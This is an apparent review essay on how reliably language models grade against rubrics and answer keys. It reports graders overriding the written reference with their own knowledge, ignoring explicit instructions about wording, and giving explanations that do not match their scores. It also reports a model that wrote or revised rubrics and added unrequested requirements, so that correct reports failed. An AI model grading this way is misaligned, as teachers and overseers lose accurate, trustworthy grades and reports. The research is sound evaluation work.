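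The swaps can also be absurd. In a question about the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, the random replacement for Gianluigi Buffon is Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A human marker with that answer key would probably assume a misprint. Lee and colleagues reply that the grader should apply the reference whether or not it looks right, because facts change and some test sets contain false answers on purpose. This is convincing for changed facts, since a grader trained before an election must still accept the new president's name, but less convincing for nonsense. The graders did much better with plausible swaps, though GPT-4o still fell from 99.1% to 77.1% on the science questions and GPT-5 from 99.4% to 98.1%.

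The error seems to be uncommon without deliberate swaps. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) hand-checked 30 verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one mistake, which was of this kind. The grader accepted an answer to "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" that was true under another reading of the question but did not match the reference.

### Is stored knowledge the cause?

Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to stored knowledge, meaning what a model learned in training and can recall. Their main evidence comes from questions that a grader had answered differently from the official key. When they used the grader's own answer as the swapped reference, the gap almost vanished on NQ-Open. The graders could therefore match answers to an unofficial reference, as long as it didn't contradict their stored knowledge.

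This result is less decisive than it appears. The graders' own answers to these questions were wrong by the official key, yet they graded about as well with the official answer as with the reference that agreed with them. A difference between the reference and the grader's answer is evidently not enough to cause the failure. Perhaps the grader was unsure of its answer, or recognised the official one as reasonable once it saw it. In one example, the official answer was "separationism" and GPT-4o's was "secularism".

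The other evidence fits this narrower explanation, that graders override a reference when it conflicts with something they have learned well. The gap was larger when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. A model has much more reason to reject Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man* than to reject an actor who rarely appears in its training data. On FreshQA, the gap was largest for facts that never change and small for facts that change quickly. SciQ, which is mostly settled science, had larger gaps than PopQA for most graders.

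School marking mostly covers settled facts, where a model's stored knowledge is strongest. The reference answer is usually true too, so it usually does no harm if the model also checks answers against what it knows. This extra criterion matters when a syllabus uses a simplification that the model would correct, or when the rubric deliberately asks for something other than the truth, such as what a character in a novel believes.

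### Four remedies for GPT-4o

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o:

- Firmer instructions told it that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and that it must use only the reference.
- Worked examples showed answers graded against swapped references.
- Step-by-step reasoning required an explanation before the verdict.
- Repeated sampling ran the step-by-step version several times and took the majority verdict.

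The table gives the gap in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | NQ-Open, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 37.3 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| Firmer instructions | 34.1 | 22.5 | 18.5 | 21.5 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 33.3 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 40.3 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 17.8 |
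| Reasoning, repeated sampling | 65.4 | 42.7 | 16.7 | 39.6 | 11.8 |

Only firmer instructions narrowed the gap in every column, and even with them, about a third of the accuracy on the science questions was still lost. Worked examples made little difference with random swaps, and they widened the gap on all four collections with plausible swaps.

Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap on every collection when the swaps were plausible, for example from 8.4 to 2.1 points on FreshQA. When the swaps were random, it widened the gap on three of the four collections, including by 17.5 points on science. To find out why, Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations from cases in which GPT-4o had been right without reasoning and wrong with it. All 50 appealed to outside knowledge. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the reference had been swapped from Shere Khan to the actor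 Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate answer repeated the mistake, and that the right answer was Shere Khan. It then marked the candidate answer wrong even though it matched the reference. Writing out the reasoning seems to have given the model a chance to check the reference, though nobody had asked it to.

With random swaps, repeated sampling left the gap about the same on science and widened it slightly on the other three collections.

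GPT-4o did worse when asked to explain itself, while the versions of Qwen trained to reason did better than the ordinary ones. Asking for an explanation is different from training a model to reason, and the extra training may also have made the Qwen models better at following instructions. Lee and colleagues tried the remedies only on GPT-4o, so we don't know whether firmer instructions would close the gap that remains in stronger graders.

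### Following a wrong answer key

Newer models can fail in the opposite way. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 1,151 answers to physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. The models marked each answer without a solution, with the official solution, and with a deliberately false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions through small changes such as flipping a sign, doubling the main number or moving the decimal point. Three physicists had marked the same answers using the official solutions.

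The figures are the average difference from the human mark, as a share of the marks available.

| Grader | No solution | Official solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

Every model graded much less accurately with a false reference solution than with none. GPT-5.2 could mark these answers fairly well without a reference solution, but when given a false one, it deducted marks from correct answers because they differed from it. On the 652 answers to which the physicists gave full marks, the models' average error was about 0.04 to 0.12 with no solution or a correct one, and about 0.29 to 0.60 with a false one.

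Lee and colleagues count a verdict as right if it follows the false reference, while Yeadon and colleagues count it as wrong, because they compare it with marks based on the real physics. GPT-5.2 did badly in Yeadon's study because it followed the false reference, so it would presumably do well in Lee's. The false physics solutions also resemble plausible swaps more than random ones, and graders are more willing to follow plausible swaps.

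If the key has a misprint, the most useful response is to tell someone, and teachers would want that more than a grader that follows the key blindly or corrects it silently. The graders in these studies couldn't report a misprint because the standard instructions allowed only a letter in one case and a whole number of marks in the other. A grader that follows instructions well will apply a misprint to the whole class, so until grading systems have a place for such warnings, the key needs checking before use.

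### Reversed criteria

Most rubrics have criteria, not just a reference answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) studied whether verdicts depend on what a criterion requires. They trained a small classifier to predict a grader's verdicts on HealthBench from the text of the criteria, without seeing the answers. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers.

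But even a perfect grader's verdicts would be partly predictable from a criterion's wording, because a criterion that requires the exact dose of a drug is harder to meet than one that requires general advice. To get around this problem, Bagaria and colleagues took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers by two small models, Gemma and Llama, and had Mistral-7B rewrite a criterion for each to mean the opposite. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B, judged the same answer under both versions. It reversed its verdict in 16.8% of pairs for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

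These percentages almost certainly exaggerate the failure, because the correct verdict doesn't always flip when a criterion is reversed. If "rules out distance as the cause" becomes "does not rule out distance as the cause", every answer meets exactly one of the two versions, so the verdict should flip. If it becomes "states that distance is the cause", a pupil who never mentions distance meets neither version, so "not met" is correct both times.

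This seems to have happened often. Of Gemma's answers, 82.4% got "not met" under both criteria, and only 0.8% got "met" under both, which would be a contradiction on either kind of reversal. For Llama's answers, the shares were 64.7% and 3.1%. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversed criteria by hand, but they don't report how many were strict opposites. The grader is also weak and did far worse than GPT-4o even on Pan and colleagues' easier criteria. The study is a good reason to run this test on stronger graders with carefully written opposites, but it provides little evidence of how they would do.

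*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses real criteria that favour different answers, rather than artificial reversals. Graders saw an image, a question and two answers, and chose the better one on a single criterion at a time. One answer might be more creative while the other had fewer factual errors. Human annotators preferred different answers on different criteria for 206 of the 299 open-ended prompts, so a grader that picked the same answer on every criterion could not be right each time.

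None of the 25 models got every criterion right on more than 32.78% of open-ended prompts or 53.17% of reasoning problems. This measure is demanding because the open-ended prompts have between three and four criteria on average. A grader that was right 72% of the time on each criterion, with independent errors, would get about a third of the prompts entirely right. Xiong and colleagues had also removed the pairs on which three strong models agreed about overall quality, which left harder ones. The models, which include o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier.

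### Reversed scales

The numbers attached to the levels are also part of the standard. In most rubrics 5 is better than 1, but a rubric can use the opposite order, as German school grades do. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers and kept the descriptions the same, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent". A grader that follows the descriptions should give an excellent answer a 1, and its scores should be the same as before once they are converted back to the usual scale.

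Some scores would change even without the reversal, because graders are inconsistent. Kim and colleagues therefore graded everything twice on the normal scale and subtracted the agreement between the normal and reversed scales from the agreement between the two normal runs. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 gave the same score on both scales about equally often, 80.8% and 81.9% of the time. But Gemma repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time on the normal scale, and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. The reversal therefore lowered Gemma's agreement by about 17 points and GPT-5.4's by about 4.

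The reversal caused a drop of more than 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven graders and five benchmarks. On most benchmarks, it affected GPT-5.4 much less than it did the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini.

| Benchmark | Scale | GPT-4o-mini, points lost | GPT-5.4, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | 1–5 | 24.9 | 4.2 |
| BiGGen-Bench (varied tasks) | 1–5 | 24.2 | 4.2 |
| MT-Bench (conversations) | 1–10 | 27.2 | 15.5 |
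| JudgeBench (objective correctness) | 1–5 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| RewardBench (preferences and safety) | 1–5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |

On the summaries, consistency (whether the source text supports the summary's claims) was the least affected criterion for six of the seven graders. Coherence and relevance were affected more. The accuracy studies showed a similar pattern, with graders doing best on criteria they could check against something. GPT-5.4 was the exception and lost more on consistency than on any other criterion.

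Reversing a scale is a milder test than reversing a criterion, because the grader can judge the work correctly and still give the number that would fit the usual scale. The resulting score is just as wrong, and using a conventional scale avoids that risk.

### Reversed and damaged answers

Bagaria and colleagues also held the criterion fixed and changed the answer. Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy a HealthBench criterion and another to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B judged both. In 37.7% of the 493 pairs it accepted the first and rejected the second, as it should. In 17.8% it did the reverse. It accepted both answers in 21.7% and rejected both in 22.7%.

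The grader accepted 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, so the answer influenced the verdict, but weakly. A vague reversal of the criterion can't explain this result, although Mistral-7B may not always have written the kind of answer it was asked for. The grader also did not reject everything, which makes loosely reversed criteria a more likely reason for the many double rejections in the reversed-criterion test.

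In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu gradually damaged existing answers by negating statements, deleting parts at random or adding irrelevant text. They measured how scores on HealthBench and another benchmark, WildBench, fell as the damage increased. Negation lowered scores quickly, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect. Lowering the score by a quarter often took changes to more than 35% of the sentences.

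The plain-language summary of *RubricRobustness* treats this as a blind spot in the graders, arguing that a trustworthy grader should lower its score whenever an answer gets worse. That principle conflicts with following the rubric. If the pupil added three sentences about football to the seasons answer, it would still earn the points for tilt and sunlight, and only the clarity criterion could justify a deduction. A grader that deducted more would be using a substituted criterion. If a grader doesn't penalize padding, the rubric may have no criterion against it, and Sharma and colleagues recommend the test for checking what a rubric covers.

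Negating a statement in an answer doesn't always change the score the answer deserves. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), which tests graders of factual accuracy with automatically altered answers, notes that an edit to a long answer can miss the core fact. For instance, changing "its hot there" to "its not hot there" damages the pupil's explanation, but the answer still says that Earth has a tilt, and a grader that follows the rubric should still give the point for it.

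## What criteria do models use in place of the written ones?

Experiments with swapped reference answers showed that models can grade by their own stored knowledge instead of the written criteria. Researchers have found other substitute criteria, mainly by comparing a model's overall scores with its scores on each criterion, or by changing one feature of the work and checking whether the score changes.

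### Style

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) reported an early case using Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a grader compares chatbots' answers with those of a fixed version of GPT-4. They asked the grader which answer it preferred overall and on each of five criteria, but didn't tell it how much each criterion should count. The table shows how closely the chatbots' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over four graders.

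| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations don't prove that style decided the overall scores. They compare whole chatbots, and a better chatbot tends to be better in several ways, which would explain why correctness also has a correlation of 0.881. The same grader gave all the scores, so its overall impression may have determined the style score (a halo effect) instead of the reverse. Most of the chatbots had nearly the same safety score, so safety could explain little of the variation in overall scores.

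Feuer and colleagues got stronger evidence by altering the highest-scoring chatbot's answers and having GPT-4o-mini grade them again. Repetitive wording lowered the chatbot's score by 8%, one wrong fact in each answer by 13%, compression by 63%, and a sarcastic tone by 96%. The figures for sarcasm and wrong facts aren't directly comparable, because the sarcastic version changed the whole answer and the wrong version changed only one fact. The drop for compression is harder to reconcile with the written criteria, because conciseness was one of the five and the instructions for compressing the answers ruled out removing any factual claims.

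Researchers can also look for outside influences by calculating how much of a grader's overall verdict follows from its own criterion scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes one such measure, called schematic adherence. It fits the overall verdict $o_i$ on each answer as a weighted sum of the criterion scores $f_{ij}$:

$$o_i=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_j f_{ij}+\varepsilon_i$$

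The measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the best-fitting weights $\beta_j$ explain. A second version of the formula adds squares and products of the criterion scores, and the paper uses the higher of the two $R^2$ values. In an earlier study that the paper cites, $R^2$ ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini.

The paper attributes the unexplained variance to bias from outside the rubric, but some of it may be random. A high $R^2$ doesn't prove that the grading is good, because a grader that based its overall verdict entirely on its style score would get an $R^2$ of 1. The measure also misses cases where a grader substitutes its own standard within a criterion, such as lowering a clarity score because of missing apostrophes.

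### Informal wording and language errors

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, directly tested how wording affects grades. They wrote 60 good answers, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one with informal language ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides") and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two models graded everything from 1 to 10. They were told to judge only the content and not to penalize grammar, spelling, style or informal language.

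The essays lost points anyway. The table gives the average loss compared with the original version.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

In mathematics and programming, no change cost more than 0.40 points on average, and only one of the 12 differences was statistically significant.

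All three kinds of change lowered the essay scores, even though the graders had explicit instructions to ignore them. However, wording and content are harder to separate in an essay than in an equation. Slang can weaken an argument, and the comparison relies on the researchers' judgment that their rewrites preserved the content. Grammar errors isolate wording better, because a missing article rarely changes an argument, and they had the smallest effect. Both models also date from 2024.

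*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found signs of a similar penalty in 5,269 real student essays graded by six GPT and Llama models, the newest being GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout. On the two sets of school essays, the models' QWK with the human raters was below 0.30, while two raters reached 0.72 with each other. Mathew and colleagues then read essays on which the scores differed most. The models often gave higher scores than the raters did to short, thin essays that addressed the question. They gave lower scores to well-developed essays with small spelling or punctuation mistakes, and often mentioned those mistakes in their feedback.

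Mathew and colleagues conclude that the graders rely on different signals from the human raters. Score compression, also found in the same data, would produce much of this pattern alone. A grader that avoids both ends of the scale will overrate the weakest essays, which are mostly short. It will also underrate the essays with the top human score, and a grammar checker found at least one error in every one of those. The rubrics for two of the three sets score language, so on those sets the graders may be giving a written criterion too much weight rather than applying an unwritten one.

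### Credit for plausible solutions

Models tend to give too much credit when they grade mathematics. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 high-school students' answers to 14 exam problems. Four models graded them using a reference solution with points for each step. The most accurate, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the expert's score on 37.9% of the answers and was off by two or more points on 26.3%. GPT-5.2 was off by that much on 41.1%. Ambiguity in the rubric can't explain most of these errors, because a second human marker matched the first on 82% of a sample of 50 answers and was never off by two points.

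Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In 26 cases the dispute was about how many points to deduct for an error, in 20 about gaps in the logic, and in 18 about missing or unconventional steps. Gemini gave too many points in all four cases they describe in detail.

One student, asked to simplify a trigonometric function, wrote 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini labeled this a major error but gave credit for the later steps because they followed from the wrong function. It gave 11 points out of 14, and the expert gave 2. In a geometry problem, a student stated the side lengths "by the Law of Cosines" without showing the algebra. Gemini treated the phrase as evidence that the student had done the algebra and gave 14 points, while the expert gave 9.

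In these cases, Gemini seems to have graded on whether the solution was broadly on the right track. The experts' standard for these problems required specific steps, but Gemini gave points for steps that were wrong or missing. Its approach resembles a familiar way of marking, since many exam boards award marks for correct work after an early mistake.

The graders did better on solutions to the same problems written by language models imitating students. Gemini matched the experts on 67.6% of those, compared with 37.7% of the real students' answers. Untidy presentation doesn't seem to explain the gap, because when Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 badly graded student answers in a standard format, Gemini was still off by at least two points on 88.9% of them. A school that tests a grader only on AI-written answers could therefore greatly overestimate how well it grades real students' work.

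### Do explanations show what drove the score?

The trigonometry case also shows that a model's comments can be a poor guide to its score. A teacher who read only Gemini's comment about a major error would expect a low score. In another case, Gemini noted that a student hadn't proved a general claim and had added up a series wrongly, yet it gave 10 points where the expert gave 5. These are two selected cases from one grader, so we can't infer from them how common the problem is.

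*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes similar cases in which graders chose between two answers using a human-written rubric. One rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The grader wrote that answer B failed this requirement, then chose B for its better explanation. In another case, both answers met every criterion, so the grader chose the one it said fitted better with healthy hydration practices, which the rubric didn't mention. In these cases the graders' explanations did reveal the substituted criterion, but only to someone who compared them with the rubric.

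A model's explanations and scores usually agree at least in direction. Among the essays Mathew and colleagues studied, those that a model scored higher also got more praise and less criticism from it. But the model wrote the score and the feedback in the same response, so both could reflect one general impression. Their agreement doesn't establish that the faults in the feedback caused the deductions.

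DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, compared models' reasons for their grades with those of clinicians. Three models assessed whether chatbots' answers to medical questions left out important information. In 8,725 cases, the answer was incomplete by both the model's assessment and the clinicians' standard. GPT-5 Mini then compared the reasons and found the same main omission in only 24.6% of the pairs, partial overlap in 45.2%, and no overlap in 30.2%. In one case about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician's reason was that the answer lacked advice to avoid weights that could fall on the abdomen. The model's reason was that it lacked warning signs and a mention of conditions such as preeclampsia.

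A correct verdict is therefore little evidence that the grader found the right fault. But we should expect some of the mismatch, because these graders could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones. Given a random answer of each kind, a grader ranked the complete one higher 49% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, rubric and dataset, while guessing would give 50%. Many of the shared verdicts must then be coincidences.

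The comparison also doesn't show whether the explanations accurately described the graders' own scoring. If a grader lowered a score because the answer didn't mention preeclampsia, an explanation saying so would be accurate even if no clinician shared the concern. Testing an explanation requires changing the work and scoring it again. Suppose a grader gives the pupil's answer about the seasons a 1 for clarity and explains that the last sentence is too vague. If the teacher makes that sentence precise and the score stays at 1, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

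### Criteria that models write themselves

Researchers can also learn which standards models favour by having the models write the rubric. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers and knew which answer in each pair people preferred. Annotators saw only the request and wrote each rubric as a short yes-or-no checklist. Models then chose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written, or with the human one. These are the results for five of the seven models.

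| Grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Across all seven, scores were 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human rubric than with the model's own. The scores in the first column are low partly because Zhang and colleagues favoured pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. A grader that prefers those qualities would do worse than guessing on such pairs. The gap between the rubrics might be smaller on ordinary pairs.

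The models' criteria also differed considerably from the human ones. Zhang and colleagues compared five methods of generating rubrics. Depending on the method, 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric, and the generated rubrics covered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. In one example, a user asked for code to convert every possible SQL query into another format. The human rubric required the answer to state that covering every case is unrealistic. The model's rubric instead required particular software libraries that the user hadn't asked for. With that rubric, the grader preferred an answer that claimed to handle everything over one that acknowledged its limits.

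*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. Five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote criteria for tasks such as summarizing news and holding a conversation. When the models had only a description of the task, an average of 67% to 92% of their criteria matched a human one.

The two results are compatible because the criteria differed in kind. Siro and colleagues asked for general qualities of a whole task, such as coherence and fluency, which any model can list. Zhang and colleagues needed requirements for a particular request, which take some thought about what the user wants. Two criteria with the same name can also set different standards. In Siro and colleagues' tests, models applied their own criteria fairly consistently but agreed less with one another.

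Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) test unnecessary requirements most directly, in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. They built 12 artificial cloud-computing systems with known security problems and prepared correct and flawed reports on each. For each system, a researcher wrote six checks, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 12 from an inventory of the system. A report had to meet every check in a set to pass it. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the grader, 95.8% of the correct reports passed the human checks and 4.2% passed the model's. Grading with Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.5 changed these figures by a few percentage points.

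Nearly all the checks that failed correct reports required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. The effect looks extreme because a report must meet every check, so one unnecessary requirement is enough to fail it. When Asgari and colleagues allowed one failed check on another set of model-written checks, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%. Opus also worked from the inventory alone, so it had to guess what a report should include.

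In this experiment, the graders applied the written checks, but Opus had already substituted its own criteria when it wrote them. A grader can therefore follow its rubric closely and still enforce a model's idea of a good report. Asking a model to review the rubric made this worse. Opus revised the human-written checks four times, with instructions to look for ambiguities and gaps. In two runs, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% and 11.1%, mostly because Opus had added requirements that reports advise on how to fix the problems.

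### Why do graders substitute criteria?

Models may grade by preferences learned in training. Jadhav and colleagues conjecture that models mostly encounter informal language in forum posts and social media, and so learn to associate it with poor work. Qwen's training data were more multilingual than Llama's, and Qwen took off fewer points for non-native phrasing. But it also took off fewer for slang and grammar errors, so it may have been less harsh overall.

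Kim and colleagues' reversed scales are better evidence that models have grading habits of their own, because only the numbers changed. A larger model doesn't necessarily have weaker habits. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was more affected by the reversal than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks. This experiment can't show that the habits come from training either. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models on different data and comparing their grading.

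Graders may also take shortcuts by judging something easy to recognise instead of something hard to check. A correct final answer is easier to recognise than a complete argument, and in the geometry problem Gemini inferred the missing algebra from the correct result. If shortcuts are the cause, irrelevant features should matter most where the real criterion is hardest to check. Jadhav and colleagues found that wording mattered in essays and hardly at all in programming, which fits this explanation but also fits the simpler one that models treat wording as part of what makes an essay good.

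Mao and colleagues propose that students reason in ways that are unfamiliar to models. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, predict the next step in faulty solutions written by students and by language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions averaged 0.11 for the students' steps and 0.33 for the language models' steps. This compares group averages, so it doesn't establish that the least predictable answers were the ones graded incorrectly.

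The best-tested explanation is that graders fill gaps in the rubric. Asgari and colleagues tested this by varying the rubric while keeping the reports the same. When they asked for an overall verdict without any criteria, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a security problem, since it had no instruction to check for completeness. With two, four and six of the human checks, it caught 52.1%, 74.0% and 100% of the flawed reports, and its pass rate for correct reports didn't change.

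On a general scale from 1 to 5, where a report needed a 5 to pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The three models had agreed within a few points with specific checks. Without a definite standard for a 5, each apparently used its own. All three are Claude models, and models from different companies might differ even more.

### Gaps on which examiners disagree

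People also fill gaps in rubrics, and not always in the same way. The Thai bar-exam study that Nagl cites, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), contains an example. Under the official grading regulation, an answer with the right conclusion gets 0 or 1 points out of 10 if its reasoning is unusable, 5 or 6 if acceptable, and 7 or 8 if good. The regulation doesn't specify how to classify reasoning that omits a decisive section of the law.

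Three answers to a question about company directors had this fault. They reached the right conclusion from Section 1023 of the Thai civil code but didn't cite Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that is decisive in the official answer. The table shows the scores from the three examiners and from the three models that Akarajaradwong and colleagues studied most closely.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
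|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All three models mentioned the missing section in their explanations for all three answers, so they hadn't overlooked it. They differed from examiner A about how serious the omission was. The examiners weren't generally inconsistent, since on the ten answers to the other two questions, the examiners and the three models had the same level of agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75).

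Akarajaradwong and colleagues grouped 22 models with examiners B and C, but the group is loose because it includes every model that averaged at least 5 on the three answers. By their reported averages, 16 of the 22 fell within the range of 6 to 8 that B and C used, four were slightly below it, and two were above it. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to examiner A, with scores of 5.5, 1 and 0.5.

With only three answers and one dissenting examiner, we can't conclude that models generally adopt the majority's reading. But the case does show that a panel of models used to find gaps in a rubric can miss them. The models mostly agreed about these answers, so their scores gave little sign that the regulation was unclear, though this was obvious from the examiners' scores.

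### When is a substituted criterion an error?

Using an unwritten criterion is clearly an error if the instructions exclude it, as they did for informal wording in Jadhav and colleagues' test. It is also an error if the rubric assigns points to particular steps and the grader awards them for something else. Gemini's generous grading of plausible solutions is an error of this second kind, even though another exam might allow it.

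The case of style is less clear. Feuer and colleagues gave the grader five criteria without weights and expected it to weigh them equally. The instructions did not require equal weighting, so a grader could have counted correctness double without breaking any rule. A large penalty for compressing an answer is much harder to defend, because the instructions listed conciseness as a virtue.

The bar exam regulation supports both readings, so neither examiner A nor the models misapplied it. But the choice of reading decides whether a candidate gets 1 point or 7, and the people responsible for the exam should make that choice. If a grader makes it without telling them, they may not know there was a choice.

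The seasons rubric has a gap of this kind because it doesn't define its "partly clear" level. A grader could reasonably lower the clarity score for spelling mistakes that made a sentence hard to follow, but the pupil's missing apostrophes don't obscure anything.

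## What happens when a rubric has many criteria?

Every criterion in a rubric is another chance for the grader to make a mistake. If a grader judges each criterion correctly with probability $p$ and its mistakes are independent, it judges all $n$ criteria correctly with probability $p^n$. At 98% accuracy per criterion, it judges all 20 criteria of a rubric correctly about 67% of the time ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$). The table gives this probability for other cases.

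| Accuracy per criterion | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria | 40 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1% |

Even doctors would do badly if they had to match the majority on every criterion. In Rao and Callison-Burch's HealthBench sample, individual physicians agreed with the majority 87.3% of the time. At that rate, a physician would match the majority on all ten criteria of a rubric only 26% of the time, assuming agreement on each criterion is independent.

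How much this matters depends on how the verdicts are combined into a score. If 20 criteria are worth one point each, a grader with 98% accuracy on each criterion makes 0.4 mistakes per answer on average, and at most 6% of its totals are off by more than one point. If an answer has to meet every criterion to pass, the same grader fails a third of the answers that deserve to pass.

Mistakes are only approximately independent, because some answers are harder to judge than others. Mistakes cluster in the harder answers, so more answers have none than if mistakes were independent. With 20 criteria and 98% accuracy, the share of answers with no mistakes could be anywhere from 60%, if no answer contains more than one mistake, to 98%, if all the mistakes fall in the same few answers. The accuracy $p$ may also fall as the rubric gets longer.

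### Writing under many rules

Most research on long lists of requirements concerns writing, not grading. In these studies, a model writes a text that must follow several simple rules at once, and a program checks the text against each rule.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them for business reports that contained between 10 and 500 given words. With 500 words, even the best model included only 68% of them. Performance declined differently across models, as Kutomanov (2026) notes in *Instruction Capacity*. OpenAI's o3 was almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily and GPT-4o declined exponentially. At 150 to 200 words, the models missed words from the end of the list noticeably more often than words from the start. The software company Arize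 reran the test nearly a year later and found that newer models do far better (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*).

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, added up to ten rules of different kinds, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas, to the same writing tasks. Their results can be used to check the compounding calculation. Each prediction in the table is a success rate raised to the tenth power.

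| Model | One rule alone | Each rule, among ten | All ten, predicted from one alone | All ten, predicted from rate among ten | All ten, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |

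The calculation works well with success rates measured among ten rules and badly with rates measured one rule at a time. Harada and colleagues made the same comparison more carefully, using each rule's own success rate, and found an average error of 2 percentage points with the rates measured among ten rules and 34 with those measured one at a time. Anyone who tests a grader on single criteria and multiplies the results could similarly overestimate how well it handles the whole rubric in one request.

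Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on up to 12 rules and directly measured whether failures on different rules were independent. The correlation between failures on a pair of rules averaged only 0.067. The exceptions were rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences usually also breaks a rule about the first letter of each sentence.

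The calculation still fails if the success rate is an average over very different models. With eight rules, the models Vasileva tested followed 41% of the individual rules. The expected share of texts following all eight would then be $0.41^8$, or less than 0.1%. The actual share was 5.7%, probably because a few strong models produced most of the complete successes. GPT-5.5 passed 79.8% of all its checks, while Kimi K2.6 passed only 15.5%.

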